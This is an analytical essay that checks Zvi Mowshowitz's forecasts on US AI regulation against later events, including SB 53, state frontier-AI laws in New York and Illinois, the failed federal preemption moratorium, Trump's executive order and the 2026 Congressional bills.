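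SB 53 also disproves his claim, made before and after the veto, that SB 1047 was probably the lightest bill anyone would ever get. SB 53 is much lighter, and it became law within a year. Anthropic endorsed it, and Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called it a positive step. Opponents of SB 1047 show little sign of regret. That bill included audits and a legal standard of care, while SB 53 mostly requires the large labs to publish documents many of them were already writing.

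Mowshowitz argued in the guide that there was no plausible world in which defeating SB 1047 would probably lead to a "better" bill. He had grown more certain, since three months earlier he had listed the risk of blocking a better bill among SB 1047's real drawbacks. After SB 53, he will seem right to people who wanted the audits and wrong to people who feared them, so his claim is an assessment rather than a prediction. He still supported SB 53.

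### New York and Illinois

New York followed California with the RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025. Mowshowitz went through the text that month, as he had with SB 1047, and supported it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). SB 1047 would also have required incident reports within 72 hours.

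Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, restored a larger piece of SB 1047. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028 and will provide some evidence on whether Mowshowitz was right that an audit is cheap, though his forecast remains void because it was about California's bill.

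With these laws, the model-based approach has spread to three large states, and each successive law has kept or added to the duties in California's. If that continues, opponents of SB 1047 might yet regret its veto. But Mowshowitz warned that use-based rules would make them regret it, and the Illinois audits would be a different reason. On the evidence to December 2026, he was wrong that they would regret it.

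### What happened to use-based rules

Colorado had already passed the best example of the kind of law Mowshowitz feared. In May 2024, four months before Newsom's veto, Governor Jared Polis signed an act to prevent discrimination when AI is used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like. It imposed duties on both developers and users of AI. The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June 2026, and before that date they replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027.

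Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, and Texas scaled back its own before passing it. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. Companies complained about such bills much as Mowshowitz had predicted, but early enough to stop or weaken many of them. He had expected politicians to choose this alternative to SB 1047, and underestimated how unattractive they would find it.

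California did regulate some uses of AI. It adopted rules on automated decisions in employment, and Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. These measures support part of Mowshowitz's forecast, but they don't amount to a general regime like Europe's. They also exist alongside SB 53, while he had expected use-based regulation to take the place of any law like it.

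He made a smaller prediction about AB 2013, a 2024 law that since January 2026 has required developers to describe their training data. He worried that companies might have to admit using copyrighted material without permission, which would make them easier to sue. But he also presumed that they would give almost no information in some of their answers, for instance by saying that the data helped the system predict text. The leading labs' statements were short and general, as he had presumed.

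Europe's timetable has also slipped. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed that August. The many requirements for high-risk uses, which Mowshowitz had in mind when he told Californians what to expect, were due in August 2026. The EU has postponed most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules.

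By the end of 2026, the model tier that the LessWrong reader had pointed to was in operation, but the requirements for high-risk uses were not. Mowshowitz had predicted that a list of regulated uses would keep expanding once it existed. So far, European governments have delayed theirs before it could have much effect. He also argued in the guide that the EU's approach would slow AI far more than SB 1047 while preventing less catastrophic harm. SB 1047's effects can't be observed because it was vetoed, and it is too early to judge the EU's because the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

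Mowshowitz's overall forecast after the veto was partly right. Newsom signed more consequential laws, as Mowshowitz had predicted, but the most important of them regulated models, the opponents of SB 1047 got a lighter law than that bill, and California didn't adopt the European regime he had warned of. The comeback he had allowed for only "in theory" took exactly one year. He gets some credit for mentioning the possibility, though he apparently didn't think it likely.

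His prediction about public opinion held up better. In a poll taken shortly before the veto, 62% of respondents supported SB 1047 and 25% opposed it. Ball had helped write the wording so that neither side could call it slanted. Mowshowitz accepted that few voters had thought much about the subject, but he wrote that the public disliked AI, broadly supported regulating it, and would not change its mind. Two years later, the public still held both views.

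## The federal attempts to block state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

In late August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which was close to reaching Newsom's desk, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Mowshowitz agreed that a federal law would be better but called himself "a realist about Congress". He didn't expect Congress to act similarly "any time soon even if Harris wins and certainly if Trump wins", but said he would be happy to be wrong.

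Trump won, and by December 2026 Congress had passed nothing resembling SB 1047. Mowshowitz's prediction was right, except for the half about Kamala Harris, which can't be tested. It didn't take much foresight, since Congress has failed for decades to pass even a general privacy law. But much of his case against preemption depends on this prediction, because if Congress won't regulate AI, a federal ban on state laws leaves almost no AI law.

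### The moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI, existing or future, for ten years, with exceptions that included criminal law. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the package, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was there and would vote against the package if it came back from the Senate with the clause intact.

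Supporters chose this package because it was a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd rule requires everything in such a bill to concern the budget, so the House had attached the moratorium to $500 million for the Commerce Department's computer systems. In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, Weil (2025) thought it absurd to claim that the department couldn't upgrade its software unless every state stopped regulating AI for a decade.

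In June the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants, Transformer reported in *The moratorium fight continues*. States that kept enforcing their AI laws would lose access to $500 million in new money, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, decided that the moratorium could stay in the package, the CDP Institute reported in *Moratorium on State AI Regulation Passes Senate Hurdle*. But in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) still saw two unsettled problems at the end of the month, one of which concerned broadband money that predated the bill.

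By then the main threat to the moratorium was political. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported it, while a group of Republican governors wanted it removed. On Sunday 29 June its chief sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose main concern was protecting children online. They cut the term to five years and exempted child-safety laws that didn't burden AI too heavily. On Monday Blackburn decided the wording wasn't good enough and withdrew from the deal. Early on Tuesday 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the package, which it then passed 51–50.

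Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who edits the newsletter Transformer, wrote after Sunday's deal that AI safety advocates might need to reckon with how they kept "losing every single major policy fight". Blackburn backed out of the deal less than 24 hours later. "Oops", Hashim wrote in *Who really won the moratorium fight?* He followed the subject full-time and still got it wrong, so a confident forecast made that Sunday would have needed some luck to succeed.

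Mowshowitz published his 1 July post after the vote. A few days later, in his weekly post *AI #123*, he wrote that the moratorium "came dangerously close to passing", an assessment that can be checked against the Senate's numbers.

### What 99–1 shows

The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, counting two independents who sat with the Democrats. If every Democrat voted to remove a clause, four Republicans would have to join them for the motion to pass 51–49. With only three, the vote would tie 50–50 and the motion would fail unless Vice President Vance voted for it, which was unlikely.

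On Monday evening Cruz was still trying to save the moratorium. According to Mowshowitz, Cruz told the reporter Diego Areas Munhoz that "the night is young," and Areas Munhoz counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium, one too few to remove it. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, replied that there were more than three. If Areas Munhoz's count was accurate, the moratorium still had just enough support to survive a few hours before it lost by 98 votes, and "dangerously close" is a fair description. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* likewise concluded that the moratorium had briefly appeared likely to succeed.

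The final tally is a poor measure of how many senators disliked the idea. Cruz voted to remove his own clause. Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep it, and he was opposing every amendment on principle. Mowshowitz first explained the landslide by saying that no senator wanted to be on record supporting something unpopular that was going to lose anyway.

After publishing his post, Mowshowitz saw a different explanation of the 99–1 vote from Neil Chilson, a policy analyst with whom he often disagrees. Chilson said that it hadn't been a real vote and was meant to save face. Mowshowitz saw no reason to doubt him and rewrote the ending of the post to say that enough Republicans had turned against the moratorium to doom it, and that the leadership then preferred a show of unity to a roll call that exposed each senator's position. Chilson's account implies that a large bloc of Republicans still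 wanted preemption, so its prospects were better than a 99–1 defeat would suggest.

### His forecasts after the vote

After the moratorium's defeat, Mowshowitz warned that it "doesn't mean they won't try again" and described the moratorium as probably a reconnaissance for some future attempt. The first remark is too weak to be a prediction on its own, but together they amount to a correct prediction that supporters would be back. It was an easy one to make, because Cruz and Brett Guthrie, the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, were saying so themselves that week, as Transformer reported.

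His other forecast was that the political mood would "change again soon". He pointed to the vote and to a House committee hearing on China in June, where members had taken the prospect of very powerful AI seriously. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described the same shift as more durable than the one in 2023, but said this might be wishful thinking. The mood did change. By November, as Mowshowitz reported, officials were calling for interventions that he would strongly oppose, and the following June the White House asked developers to submit their models for testing. But he had said that the change would come for better and for worse, so a change in either direction would have confirmed his forecast. The forecast was still more hopeful than his view in February, after the Paris summit, that the window for federal regulation might already be closed.

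### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republicans were looking at adding preemption to the defence bill, according to remarks circulated by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2025). The bill is attractive because Congress passes it every year. Republicans began the push on 20 November without publishing any text, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025). Senator Richard Blumenthal promised that Democrats would block it. In early December Scalise gave up and conceded that the defence bill wasn't the "best place" for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* suggested that this defeat might hurt the industry more than the one in July.

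Mowshowitz discussed the push that November in *AI #143*, focusing more on the terms of a deal than on its chances. He could see a case for a moratorium of two or three years if it came with strong federal transparency rules and the government was willing to act on what it learned, but he considered ten years unacceptable. He doubted that a deal with those conditions was on offer, because he expected the AI companies, which wanted preemption, to give "nothing, or damn close to nothing" in return unless they were forced to offer more.

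The White House had meanwhile drafted an executive order to block state AI laws without going through Congress. The draft leaked on 20 November and the administration apparently put it on hold, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed the final version on 11 December, after Congress left preemption out of the defence bill.

The order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with laws the administration considers "onerous" would become ineligible for part of their broadband funding, which the Senate had also tried to use to pressure states in June. The draft also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how the existing federal ban on deceptive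 practices applies to AI. Hayes, Schenck and colleagues (2025), in *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, expected state laws on children and on governments' own use of AI to survive.

Mowshowitz thought the lawsuits proposed in the draft were hostile but fair, because judges would decide them. He considered the main legal theories close to nonsense, including the theory that making a company disclose its safety procedures might violate its freedom of speech. He objected more to the funding condition. He argued that if the administration believed a state law was unconstitutional, it should sue the state, not withhold money that Congress had already allocated. He also pointed out that an executive order can't preempt state laws because it isn't itself a law.

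He then predicted that "this attempt won't work, as a matter of law". Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argued similarly in December that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

A year later the forecast is still open. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), a late-November review of the dispute, lists no court ruling on any of the administration's theories. The best chance of a ruling was in Colorado, where the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's 2024 law on AI discrimination. But Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled. In July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no such power.

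The order could achieve some of its aims even if it failed in court. EPIC complained that Colorado's replacement law removed many important safety and testing requirements, and a state facing two lawsuits has an obvious reason to compromise. But the legislature had already postponed the original law once before Trump signed the order, so the suits were at most part of the cause. The threat had little effect in other states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order, and Illinois enacted its audit law a month later.

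Mowshowitz also predicted the order's political effects, and was partly right. He thought that attempting preemption this way, with hostile rhetoric and no positive offer, would harden the opposition and spoil the chances of any deal that both sides could accept. His prediction about the opposition held up. By the spring of 2026 a moratorium looked "even less likely to pass", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, which attributed this to the decline of the White House's accelerationists and a backlash against data centres. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* pointed to the progress of the Illinois bill. His prediction about a deal was too strong, because a Republican and a Democrat published a draft deal within six months.

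### Congress in 2026

Blackburn, who had opposed the moratorium, introduced the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in December 2025, which would create a single national framework, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*. This fits Chilson's account of the 99–1 vote, in which some of the senators who removed the moratorium objected to its terms and were willing to override the states on better ones.

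On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own framework, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it light on protection. Mowshowitz's one-line summary of it, in *AI #161 Part 2*, began "Business as usual". In November he had predicted what the companies would offer, and the framework came close to that.

The draft deal came on 4 June from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would override state laws on the development of AI for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Three years was the longest term Mowshowitz had said he could accept. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Hashim doubted that it would pass in *The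 best AI bill yet may not get far*. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

Obernolte and Trahan's current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about risks. These are the main subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors and enforce laws that aren't specific to AI.

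After the Democrats won the House in November, Trahan proposed on 19 November to change the bill to what she calls floor preemption, which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. The moratorium's supporters had wanted the opposite. Anton Leicht, a policy writer who favoured a deal, had argued a year earlier that late 2025 was the last time preemption would be politically possible. That now looks correct for the kind of preemption the industry wanted. As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither version.

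### The patchwork argument

The argument for preemption is that AI companies sell the same product everywhere, so fifty sets of rules would mean fifty compliance programmes. Startups, unlike large companies, can't afford lawyers in every state. Trump used this argument in his order, warning of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump pushes back against states regulating AI with executive order*, 2025). In *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025), Andrew Ng regretted the moratorium's defeat because he expected a shifting patchwork of state laws to hamper innovation while bringing smaller benefits.

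The most persuasive supporter of this view was Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed Colorado's law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified at the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that Polis had asked Congress to preempt laws like his own state's and had endorsed the moratorium. Ball counted more than 1,000 state bills introduced in 2025, though he conceded in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* that it was unresolved how much harm they would do.

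Samuel Hammond thought that number was misleading because most bills never pass, and Mowshowitz quoted his reply in full and endorsed nearly all of it. Hammond argued that companies in almost every industry adapt to differences between states. He expected older laws that never mention AI, such as those on building data centres, to slow the technology far more than transparency reports would. But he thought rules for frontier models should be largely federal, and that Congress could reasonably override similar state laws once it had passed its own. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* went further and urged the federal government to support the states' efforts.

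Mowshowitz replied that Congress could wait until a state law caused harm and then override it, knowing by then what it needed to fix. The moratorium would have blocked laws already on the books, so its supporters plainly believed that Congress could undo a state law after the fact. He noted that people like Ball use the same reasoning to argue against regulating AI too early, saying it is better to wait until a problem appears and then deal with it. Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning for state laws but not for AI, because a bad law can be repealed, while a sufficiently powerful AI might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

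Mowshowitz's reply is weakest where it relies on Congress to act when a state goes wrong, because he also expected Congress to be unable to pass a safety law any time soon. Congress tried and failed to preempt state AI laws in July 2025 and again that December, with Republicans in control of both chambers, and hadn't managed it in 2026 either. A startup facing a bad state law could wait years for relief. He could fairly answer that those attempts failed because no state law had yet done serious damage, and that a real crisis would persuade Congress to act. That hasn't been tested, because Colorado's legislature rewrote the most criticised state law before it took effect.
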